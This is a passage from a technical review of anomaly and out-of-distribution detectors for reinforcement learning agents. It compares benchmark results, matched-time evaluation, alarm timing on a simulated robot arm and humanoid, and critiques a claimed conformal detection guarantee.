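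Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average of the last ten values, and a measure of how similar the newest value is to the other nine. The average responds to a lasting shift and the similarity to a change in short-term movement. The similarity is

k = 1.5 exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the newest value and the others. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER, although setting σ took another 100 runs.

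In 24 tests with correlated noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 and tied in one. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 24, but in their table PEDM scored higher in one, a robot arm with strong sensor noise (0.87 to 0.82). PEDM also scored far higher on four of the five severe changes to the same arm. DEEDEE's simplicity is attractive for certification, but a detector that predicts the results of actions is still needed.

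### What the detectors learn from

PEDM, DEXTER and DEEDEE all learn from clean runs of a fixed policy. They don't need labelled anomalies for training, but someone must confirm that the recorded runs contain no faults. If the developer retrains the agent, it may visit different states, and the detector will need new recordings.

All these experiments took place in simulators. A real vehicle never moves exactly like its simulated version, so a detector trained on simulated clean runs might mistake ordinary driving for changed dynamics. Recording clean runs on the real vehicle avoids this problem, but someone must then supervise the vehicle until the detector is trained.

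Some agents continue learning after deployment. The detector in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors such an agent's errors in predicting the environment. It compares recent errors with a moving baseline, so gradual learning doesn't cause alarms. But the baseline could also adjust to slow wear and hide it.

Most detectors that watch an agent ignore reward, even though the agent was trained using it. A simulator can calculate reward from facts that a real machine may be unable to measure, such as the exact distance to an obstacle, so a detector that depended on reward might have no input after deployment. One exception is *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), which compares both predicted rewards and predicted observations with the actual ones.

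A detector that ignores reward will miss a change in the task if the physics stays the same. For example, if the vehicle must now avoid an area it used to cross, every transition will still look normal.

### Nine faults on a simulated lunar lander

The studies above used different faults and different measures, which makes their detectors hard to compare. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on the same nine faults in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The state has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and spin, and two that record whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing.

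Every detector learned from the same 30 clean runs of one trained agent. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166 and continued to the end, leaving up to 334 steps to detect it. There were 20 faulty runs for each fault. For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and that detector's average delay. If a detector never raised an alarm, its delay counted as 334 steps.

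| Fault | Effect | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in the wrong order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
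| Observation delay | Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | An engine command repeats | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | Each change in state is too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | The same, but only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | The same, building up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

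Mittag and colleagues simulated the first five faults by altering recordings of normal flights. The agent had flown with correct readings, so these tests don't include the wrong actions that faulty sensors would cause. They applied the other four during flight, because a stuck engine or a change in the physics has to affect the spacecraft's path.

Sensor faults that visibly disturbed the readings were easy to detect. Delayed readings were much harder to detect because a reading from a few steps earlier is still ordinary. Detection also depended on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC for dynamics scaling rose from 0.608 when each change in state was 15% too large to 0.927 when it was 120% too large. A claim about detecting "changed dynamics" is therefore of little use without the size of the change.

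### Matched-time evaluation

Many earlier studies, including those of PEDM and DEXTER, compared a detector's scores before and after a fault began in the same run. A detector can do well on this comparison just by tracking time. Suppose a detector outputs only the step number, and the fault begins at step 166. Every score after the fault begins is higher than every score before it, so the detector gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0 without using any information about the fault.

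Matched-time evaluation removes this advantage. For each faulty run, Mittag and colleagues recorded a clean run with the same random seed and compared the two runs' scores over the same steps, all after step 166. The step-number detector produces identical scores in both runs, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

One of the eight detectors behaved much like this. It measured Lyapunov divergence, how quickly the lander's path separates from similar paths in the clean data. Its average AUROC was 0.901 under the old comparison but 0.539 under matched-time evaluation. When Mittag and colleagues gave it clean runs and labelled everything after step 166 as faulty, it scored 0.812, although the runs contained no faults. PEDM's average fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

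The same effect may explain odd results in the earlier studies. In the PEDM study, several other detectors scored below 0.3 for minor changes on the pole-balancing cart, far worse than chance. Haider and colleagues traced this to the unusual movements at the start of each run, which scored higher than the later disturbances. In its own study, DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.76 for all ten minor changes but lower for the severe versions of nine of them. Drift over time could produce this pattern, although DEXTER's scores showed no such drift in later tests in other simulations.

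Matched-time evaluation has limits too. A stuck engine can keep one lander in the air after its fault-free twin has landed, so the comparison includes this difference in circumstances. Mittag and colleagues include it deliberately because it is a consequence of the fault. The method also works only in tests, because a real machine has no fault-free twin to compare with.

### Why the best-ranked detector was the slowest

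The next table gives the matched-time AUROC and delay of all eight detectors, averaged over the nine faults.

| Detector | What its score measures | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Smallest error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | Rarity in the clean data | 0.730 | 163.1 |
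| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between models' predictions | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the clean average | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Separation from similar paths | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from the clean average | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM had the best AUROC but the longest delay. On average, 81% of the available time had passed before it raised an alarm, counting runs in which it never did. The delay was long because Mittag and colleagues followed the original PEDM study and set the threshold at the highest score in the clean validation data. They used a high percentile for most other detectors.

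For example, suppose PEDM's score is usually about 1 in clean flight and about 3 after a fault, but one hard landing in the clean data scored 10. AUROC is high because the faulty scores are well above the usual clean ones, but a detector with a threshold of 10 raises no alarm. For action-conditioned dynamics, PEDM's average delay was the full 334 steps, so it essentially never raised an alarm.

A lower threshold would give earlier alarms but more false ones. A threshold low enough to flag 95% of PEDM's scores after a fault would also have flagged 37.8% of the clean scores, averaged over the nine faults. For the faults hardest to detect, no threshold would give both early alarms and few false ones.

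The time-series detector was faster. For dynamics scaling, it had an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 26.9 steps. But its threshold followed a different rule, so the two detectors' delays were not measured at the same false alarm rate. A fair comparison would set each detector to the same number of false alarms per run and then measure delay.

### ACTI: comparing forward and backward predictions

A second paper from the same team, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a detector called ACTI. A large prediction error is ambiguous, because the transition may be abnormal or simply hard to predict. ACTI tries to distinguish these cases with two neural networks. The forward model predicts how the state will change after an action. The reverse model starts from the next state and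 the same action and predicts the step back to the previous state. Their difference is

iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

where q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the forward and reverse models assign to the transition. If a transition is merely hard to predict, both densities should be low, and the difference should cancel the difficulty.

ACTI then compares iₜ with its normal value at the same step of a run:

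zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from separate clean runs. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

The evaluation tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. For each agent, 30 clean runs were used to train the detectors, 20 to establish the normal values for each step, 20 to set the thresholds, and another 20 for testing. The analysis treated each agent as one observation, to avoid counting thousands of related steps as independent evidence.

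ACTI had the highest average matched-time AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. Its lead over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. ACTI took less than two microseconds per transition, about a hundredth of PEDM's time. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, which could be too slow for a controller that acts 50 times a second.

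The average covers only four faults: sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switch and a stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues selected these before testing any detector, because only these four could be adjusted reliably in every environment. The selection therefore did not favor any detector, but it left changed dynamics out of the main result. On the lunar lander, ACTI scored 0.805 for dynamics scaling and 0.724 for gradual drift. PEDM scored slightly lower on the first and slightly higher on the second.

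### The simpler version was as good or better

Mittag and colleagues also tested ACTI-Forward, which drops the reverse model but keeps the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC did not differ significantly from ACTI's, but its area under the precision–recall curve was slightly and significantly higher, and it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner on average. They therefore recommend the simpler version. They suggest that comparing each step with its normal value may already remove part of the difficulty the reverse model was meant to cancel.

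Their other tests suggest that two changes did help. In tests at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 but added four steps of delay. Including the action raised AUROC by 0.010 over all severities. In an early test with one agent and the old before-and-after comparison, including the action had appeared to help nine times as much.

Averaging therefore contributed about as much as ACTI's 0.041 lead over PEDM. PEDM doesn't average its score over several steps, so adding this averaging might bring it close to ACTI. The results are stronger evidence for averaging over several steps than for any particular way of modelling transitions.

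Calibrating each step separately raised AUROC by only 0.009 but shortened the delay by 16 steps. This method requires runs that start in similar conditions and follow a similar course, as landings do. A delivery vehicle that works all day could be in a different situation each time it reaches a given step, so its developer might have to calibrate by location or type of manoeuvre instead.

### Delay and false alarms

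In the ACTI study, nearly all the detectors used a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean steps. At this threshold, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps and ACTI's was 11.1, but the difference was not significant. The faults and environments differed from those in the first benchmark, but the lower threshold is probably a large part of why PEDM no longer appeared slow.

These delays look less impressive given the false alarm rate. Flagging 5% of steps means about 25 false flags in a clean run of 500 steps. It also makes short delays easier to achieve, because the first flag after the fault counts as a detection even if it would have occurred anyway. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average. ACTI's averaging makes its false flags cluster, so its delay by chance alone would be longer. Its delay of 11.1 steps is therefore better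 evidence that it detects the fault than the same delay would be for PEDM.

A safety argument needs the detection delay and the false alarm rate at the same threshold. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) measures delay from the start of the anomaly or hazard to the first alert that a person or system can act on. It counts detection as evidence of protection only if a response is available in time.

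Mittag and colleagues state that alarms alone cannot guarantee safety. A missed fault may let a dangerous action continue, while false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore warnings. None of the experiments above connected an alarm to a fallback, so they don't show whether the detectors would prevent accidents. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) studied how OOD detection affects the safety of reinforcement learning systems. The experiments also give no bound on errors for new faults, although *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) claims a statistical guarantee for a detector that also models transitions.

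## A robot arm experiment: do alarms come in time to prevent accidents?

A detector can raise an alarm soon after a fault begins and still be too late, because the accident may already be unavoidable. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues examined whether alarms came in time for a simulated robot arm. They recorded when the arm dropped a box, then worked out the latest moment the arm could have stopped to prevent each drop.

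### The task and the disturbances

The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It has to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a target point, and the positions of the box and the target vary at random. At each step, the policy receives 25 numbers describing the target and the position and movement of the box and the gripper. Haider and colleagues trained the policy for three million steps and then froze it. In 100 normal runs, it succeeded 99 times, with no dangerous drops.

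They then made one change at a time and ran the same policy 100 times with each change. They counted a run as critical if the box fell more than 10 cm onto the floor or the table. The last two columns of the table come from the replays described below.

| Disturbance | Successful runs | Runs with a drop | Drops preventable by stopping | Average warning needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
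| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box moves at 0.25 metres per second | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

Task failures and accidents often did not coincide. With the large box, the arm failed the task in 86 runs but dropped the box in only 52. With the heavy box, it dropped the box in 30 runs but failed in only 18, so in at least 12 runs it dropped the box and still delivered it.

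### Three detectors with the same score

The three detectors learned from 100 normal runs. The first, a nearest-neighbour detector, measures how far the current state lies from the states in those runs. The second uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, to predict the next few states. Its score is the prediction error. The third, PEDM, predicts the result of each action.

Haider and colleagues first evaluated the detectors in the usual way, labelling every step of a disturbed run as OOD and every step of a normal run as ID. The average AUROC was 0.90 for nearest neighbours, 0.89 for the LSTM and 0.90 for PEDM, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

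These labels don't reflect when a disturbance becomes visible or when an alarm is useful. The readings don't include weight, so a heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to move it, but the steps before that still count as OOD. Steps after a drop also count as OOD, so a detector can get credit for flagging a sphere that is already on the floor.

### Replaying the accidents backwards

For the second evaluation, Haider and colleagues set each threshold so that 99% of the steps in a fresh set of normal runs passed. They then measured the buffer time, the number of steps from the alarm to the drop. In the sphere runs, nearest neighbours and the LSTM often raised the alarm only after the drop, although their AUROCs were 0.97 and 0.98, almost the same as PEDM's 0.98.

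How much buffer time is enough depends on what happens after the alarm. Here, the fallback was to stop the arm's motors. The simulation is deterministic, so the same starting conditions always lead to the same drop. Haider and colleagues replayed each run that had a drop and stopped the arm one step before the box fell. If the box still fell, they replayed the run and stopped the arm one step earlier, repeating this until they found a stopping point that prevented the drop.

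Suppose a box falls at step 40, and step 24 is the last step at which stopping the arm would prevent the fall. An alarm at step 30 comes ten steps before the accident but too late to prevent it. The detector has to raise the alarm by step 24, which means a buffer of 16 steps. At this simulator's standard rate of 25 steps a second, the average buffers in the table above are between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds.

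The next table compares the two evaluations. In the second, the detection rate is the share of runs with a drop in which the alarm came early enough. The false alarm rate is the share of disturbed runs without a drop in which the detector raised an alarm. Each cell lists the results for PEDM, the LSTM and nearest neighbours, in that order.

| Disturbance | AUROC for novelty | Detection rate, in time | False alarm rate |
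|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.94, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.98, 1.00 |
| Heavy box | 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.43, 0.13, 0.10 | 0.56, 0.54, 0.40 |
| Sphere | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.69, 0.58 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Box near the edge | 0.77, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.75, 0.67, 0.92 | 0.52, 0.70, 0.86 |
| Moving box | 0.98, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.29, 0.32, 0.18 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Average | 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.84, 0.85 |

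### The moving box

The moving box has some of the highest AUROC values and some of the lowest detection rates. Only 27 of its 68 drops were preventable. In the other 41 runs, the box fell even if the arm stopped at the start, probably because a box moving at 0.25 metres per second slides off the table unless something stops it.

The published detection rates match whole numbers of runs only if they are shares of all 68 drops. The LSTM's 0.32, for example, is 22 runs. A detector that always raised the alarm instantly would have scored 0.40 (27 of 68). The LSTM gave timely warning of about four in five of the drops that stopping could prevent. Most of its apparent failure is due to the fallback, because stopping could not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops.

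With the heavy box, by contrast, all 30 drops were preventable, but PEDM gave timely warning of only 13 and nearest neighbours of only 3. The detectors were slow or missed the disturbance altogether, though a better fallback that needed less warning might have helped.

Across all five disturbances, 151 of the 198 drops were preventable. Based on the published rates, PEDM raised the alarm in time for 122 of these, the LSTM for 108 and nearest neighbours for 90. PEDM therefore did not raise the alarm in time for 29 preventable drops, and another 47 drops would have happened with any detector.

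### Why most harmless runs set off an alarm

Of the 500 disturbed runs, 302 had no drop, and PEDM raised an alarm in about 227 of those. All of these alarms were correct as detections of novelty, because every run contained a disturbance. They count as false only because the second evaluation scores alarms against drops. A perfect novelty detector would therefore have a false alarm rate of 1.00 in every row of the table. The lower rates for the heavy box partly reflect disturbances that the detectors missed.

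Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "an overly sensitive but not very specific measure" of danger. Their claim that it is not very specific is well supported. The detectors were overly sensitive with the large box but hardly so with the heavy one, where even the best detector missed more than half of the drops.

Haider and colleagues also don't report how often the detectors would interrupt normal work. Their threshold flags about 1% of normal steps. A run in this simulator normally lasts 50 steps, so on average the threshold would flag one step in every two normal runs. Almost half of normal runs would stop needlessly if the flagged steps were spread out, but far fewer would if they came in bursts.

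This matters because disturbances are presumably rare in practice. Suppose that one run in a hundred is disturbed, with the same mix of disturbances as in the experiment, and that PEDM raises an alarm in 10% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs there would be about 40 drops, and PEDM would warn of about 24 of them in time. It would also stop 990 normal runs and about 45 disturbed but harmless ones.

### A confidence argument in three parts

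A confidence argument gives reasons to believe a safety argument. In 2011, Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and two colleagues proposed separating the two arguments. Haider and colleagues apply this idea to OOD detection and divide the confidence argument into context, evidence and inference.

Confidence in the context means confidence that the developer understands which unknown situations could arise. This requires an operational design domain and a description of how unknown situations would appear. A situation can differ from training in its individual states, the order of those states or the environment's dynamics, among other ways. The task can also change. If an arm trained to pick up boxes has to throw them, it will pass through very different states even though nothing around it has changed.

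This understanding matters because the best detector in the experiment depended on the disturbance. Nearest neighbours did best with boxes near the table's edge, where single readings are extreme, and PEDM did best with the heavy box, which responds differently to the same action. But the experiment can't establish which disturbances a real arm would meet, because Haider and colleagues chose all five themselves. They acknowledge that an "unknown unknown" strictly stops being one as soon as someone defines it. They also tested only changes in the environment, although they say that poor exploration during training and insufficient learning can make even an unchanged environment unfamiliar to the agent.

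The developer has to show that the measurements used as evidence support the claim. The experiment is most useful here, because three detectors with nearly identical average AUROC differed by up to 32 timely warnings over the same 198 drops. AUROC alone would therefore be poor evidence for a claim about preventing accidents.

To be confident in the inference, we must be confident that the detector and the fallback together reduce accidents. The replays partly support this by showing which drops could be prevented by stopping the arm. They don't measure the reduction in accidents, because no detector's alarm ever stopped the arm.

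Three of Haider's four co-authors had already used the same three parts in a 2023 paper from their institute, Fraunhofer IKS in Munich. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues look for "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might fail. An incomplete description of the environment would undermine the context, tests that leave out rare cases would undermine the evidence, and an overlooked cause of error would undermine the inference. Confidence in the argument grows as the developer rules these out. For the robot arm, the most serious defeater concerns the fallback.

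### What the do-nothing fallback leaves untested

Haider and colleagues replayed only the runs that ended in a drop. In the moving-box test, all three detectors also raised an alarm in all 32 runs without a drop. The arm had probably caught the box in many of these runs, and stopping the arm before the catch might have let the box slide off the table. A needless alarm could therefore cause an accident. Using the fallback in replays of the runs without a drop would have shown how often this happens.

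The scoring also assumes that if stopping at one moment prevents a drop, stopping at any earlier moment would too. The backward search ended as soon as it found a stopping point that worked, so it didn't test earlier ones. The assumption is reasonable for a box at rest on the table but doubtful for a moving one. Stopping may be unsafe while the box is sliding, even if it would be safe later, once the gripper holds the box.

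A fallback that caught the moving box, or lowered a heavy one gently, could prevent more drops and might need less warning. Hodge and colleagues describe systems that plan a fallback during operation. One of them, FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to help find a path that reaches a safe goal and avoids known failures. Such a fallback can do more than a simple stop, but the safety case must then cover the planner too.

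The experiment is also small, with one simulated task and one frozen policy. The test with boxes near the table's edge produced only 12 drops, so each drop changes the detection rate by about eight percentage points. The detectors may rank differently in other settings. The gap between AUROC and timely warning is more likely to persist, because the two measures count different things.

### Two earlier experiments from Fraunhofer

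Eilers and colleagues tested their monitor on agents moving around a ten-by-ten grid. They trained several agents and treated disagreement about the next move as a sign of uncertainty. Agents can also disagree because two moves are equally good, for example when the goal lies diagonally ahead. The improved monitor therefore replaces an unknown obstacle with a familiar one and checks how much the disagreement changes.

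| Monitor | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | – |
| Disagreement only | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement compared with a familiar obstacle | 0.25% | 11.2% |

Only the last monitor would meet an example safety target of 0.3%. But Eilers and colleagues assume that the agent avoids the obstacle after every alarm, so the figures measure missed warnings, and the number of collisions could be higher. The improved monitor also can't replace the unknown obstacle until that obstacle has been identified, which is much of what a detector is for. Eilers and colleagues leave finding a suitable familiar scene to future work.

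In the other experiment, described in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues used a simulated warehouse vehicle with a camera. They trained an image-reconstruction network on familiar obstacles, then ran the vehicle among unfamiliar ones about 70 times. Uncertainty was high in some crashes and in very few crash-free runs, but other crashes raised no warning. They measured uncertainty in the final state of each run, so the results can't show whether an alarm would have come early enough for the vehicle to brake.

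They also couldn't tell which crashes the unfamiliar obstacles had caused, since the vehicle might have hit a wall instead. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues say developers need to separate these cases before judging an OOD detector. Otherwise they may count accidents in familiar conditions as the detector's failures, even though it was never meant to detect them.

### Later tests that measure timing or harm

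Newer studies of robot monitors give more weight to timing. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for robots that handle objects, using a score that rewards early alarms and penalises false ones. OOD-based methods were often fairly accurate but late. With one robot policy, a method that combines novelty with uncertainty about the robot's actions had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 (the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs). Its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%.

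ReAP itself learns from both successful and failed runs and predicts the risk of an action before the robot takes it. With the same policy, its first alarm came 33% of the way through a run on average, and its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.77. However, this timing doesn't show whether the failure could still have been prevented. On real robots, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but didn't let them affect the robot, so they didn't measure whether the alarms prevented harm either.

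In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a simulated humanoid robot to measure whether alarms come in time. Their monitor estimates whether the fallback, a balancing controller, could still return the robot to a stable upright position within three seconds. The balancing controller takes over if recovery looks unlikely or if the state is so unfamiliar that the estimate is unreliable.

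The researchers pushed the walking robot at random and counted falls with and without the monitor, in 4,096 trials at each level of push. The "degraded" robot had severe sensor noise and blackouts.

| Robot and longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials in which the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy, 0.30 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
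| Degraded, no push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded, 0.30 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

For the healthy robot under the longest pushes, the monitor reduced falls from about 500 to about 366, and the fallback, a balancing controller, took over about 830 times. Feng and colleagues report that the monitor predicted every fall, but it prevented only 27% of them because the balancing controller often couldn't save the robot. They attribute most of the remaining falls to the strong randomness of the simulation and expect fewer on a real robot. A confident prediction of failure came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground, which might leave time for a different fallback that softens the fall.

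The monitor helped the degraded robot much more, but it greatly reduced availability by interrupting more than nine walks in ten. That may be acceptable while engineers are developing a new walking policy and want to protect an expensive machine, but hardly for a robot at work. Feng and colleagues also don't separate alarms about unfamiliar states from alarms about poor chances of recovery, so the share of prevented falls due to OOD detection is unknown.

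## A detector with a claimed conformal guarantee

In the robot arm experiment, each detector's threshold let through 99% of the steps in one set of normal runs, but nothing guaranteed the same rate in later runs. Under stated conditions, conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee for false alarms. Mohit Prashant and three colleagues at Nanyang Technological University use it in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* to claim a guaranteed detection rate for reinforcement learning agents. The claim doesn't hold in any useful sense, because a detector that raised alarms at random could match the promised rate.

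### Ranking a new score among known ones

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. To use it for detection, a developer needs a score that is higher for stranger inputs and a calibration set, which consists of n ID inputs that played no part in training the score. The p-value of a new input x is

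p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose nine clean readings from the cold store have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.0. A new score of 2.0 is below two of these, so its p-value is 3/10. A new score of 4.0 is above all nine, so its p-value is 1/10.

The detector flags an input when p is at most ε, the false alarm rate the engineer will tolerate. If the new reading is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It ranks first one time in ten, so ε = 0.1 gives a false alarm rate of 10%. This rate is the same whatever the score measures, but a poor score detects fewer faults than a good one.

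The argument requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration data and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but readings from a sensor that slowly warms up are not, because the highest ones tend to come last.

Nine readings are too few for a 5% limit, since the lowest possible p-value is 1/10. The engineer would need at least 19. Even then, the limit holds only on average over calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 99 independent calibration readings and ε = 5%, about one engineer in ten would get a detector whose true false alarm rate is above 8%. With 999 readings, that figure falls to about 6%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that keep the false alarm rate within the limit for a chosen share of engineers, such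 as 95%, but miss more outliers.

As an earlier section explained, none of this limits the miss rate.

### Five autoencoders and a claimed detection rate

Prashant and colleagues define a transition as OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Their detector uses conditional variational autoencoders. Each network compresses the next state into a random code and reconstructs it from that code, with the current state as an extra input. It should reconstruct familiar transitions well and unfamiliar ones badly. The networks don't receive the action, because a fixed policy determines it from the state.

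The detector works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent in its training environment and train five autoencoders, each with different starting weights.
2. Run the agent for M more steps, calculate five reconstruction errors at each step, and sort all 5M errors from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1, and use the error at position δ × 5M as the threshold.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when all five errors for a transition reach the threshold.

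According to Prashant and colleagues, this threshold guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

### Testing the claim

With one autoencoder, 1,000 calibration steps and δ = 0.05, the claimed detection rate is 95%. The threshold is the 50th lowest of 1,000 normal errors, so about 95% of normal transitions reach it and trigger an alarm. In a normal run of 500 steps, the detector would raise about 475 false alarms.

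The detection rate is 95% only if OOD errors reach the threshold at least as often as normal ones do. That is plausible for many faults, but the calibration data can't establish it. For example, when a vehicle is stuck against a wall, its next state is almost identical to its current one and may be easier to reconstruct than the next state in normal driving.

Even where the 95% detection rate is correct, it does not show that the detector can tell faults from normal operation. A program that ignored the transitions and raised an alarm at random 95% of the time would also detect 95% of every kind of fault, without any assumptions.

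The definition of OOD makes this problem unavoidable. If gravity in a simulator changes from 10 to 10.001, nearly every transition has a slightly different probability and therefore counts as OOD. No detector can flag 95% of transitions under the new gravity without also flagging about 95% of those under the old. A useful guarantee would have to exclude such tiny changes. This is consistent with the earlier proof that a developer must restrict the possible OOD inputs.

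The error probably comes from reversing a scale. Prashant and colleagues introduce conformal prediction using conformity scores, which are high for normal inputs, and reject the lowest share δ. Reconstruction errors are low for normal inputs, so cutting the sorted list at the same position accepts only the most normal 5% and flags the rest. The conventional threshold would be near the 95th percentile. However, Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also makes the false alarm rate high, which is consistent with their published threshold.

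Setting δ = 0.95 in the algorithm gives the conventional threshold. With one autoencoder and exchangeable data, about 5% of normal transitions then raise an alarm. But the claimed detection rate also drops to 5%, and the actual rate could be anything.

### Requiring all five models to agree

Prashant and colleagues use five autoencoders to reduce false alarms. With δ = 0.05, all five would reach the threshold in 77% (0.95⁵) of normal transitions if their errors were independent, and in 95% if their errors were always identical. The table gives the full range of possibilities, assuming the calibration errors are representative.

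| δ | Claimed detection rate | Normal transitions flagged by one model | Normal transitions flagged by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 75–95% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0–50% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 5% | 0–5% |

Requiring agreement also lowers the detection rate. If 95% of OOD transitions reach the threshold in each model, the 5% that fall short may be different transitions in each, so all five models might agree on only 75%. The claimed 95% then fails even under the favourable assumption about OOD errors. Setting δ = 0.01 would restore it, but the detector would flag at least 95% of normal transitions.

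Agreement can still improve the detector if errors on normal inputs vary between models while errors on OOD inputs are high in all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover whether this condition holds, so it has to be measured.

### What the experiments measured

Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on the lunar lander, a four-legged walking robot, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. In each environment they ran 1,000 episodes in unchanged conditions, 500 with random changes to the agent's actions and 500 with random physical parameters. The lander, for instance, was trained with gravity of −10 and was tested at values between −0.1 and −12.

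The overall AUROC averages two tests, one on rarely visited states in the unchanged environment, such as those with very high speeds, and one on the changed environments. Two of the baselines, PEDM and DEXTER, have results only for the second test, so the last two columns give the fairer comparison.

| Environment | Overall AUROC | AUROC in changed environments | Better of PEDM and DEXTER in changed environments |
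|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.807 | 0.762 | 0.657 |
| Walking robot | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.765 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Pole-balancing cart | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.706 |

The new detector had the highest average in all four environments, though its lead on the walking robot was small. DEXTER was better at detecting changed actions in every environment except the lunar lander.

These results are evidence that reconstruction errors help distinguish OOD transitions from normal ones, but they don't test the guarantee, because the paper reports no detection or false alarm rate for any value of δ. As a rough estimate, if normal and OOD scores followed bell curves of equal width, the overall AUROCs would imply false alarm rates of 51% to 74% at a detection rate of 95%.

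The trade-off is even harder for whole runs, because the experiment ended each episode at the first alarm. If the detector used one autoencoder and the steps were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of normal 500-step runs would require a δ of about 0.9999, and the claimed detection rate would then be 0.01% per step.

### An earlier guarantee with the same gap

Two of the four authors had already tried to bound missed detections for camera images. *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2022) uses a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that an error rate is below ε with confidence 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, not the position of a threshold.

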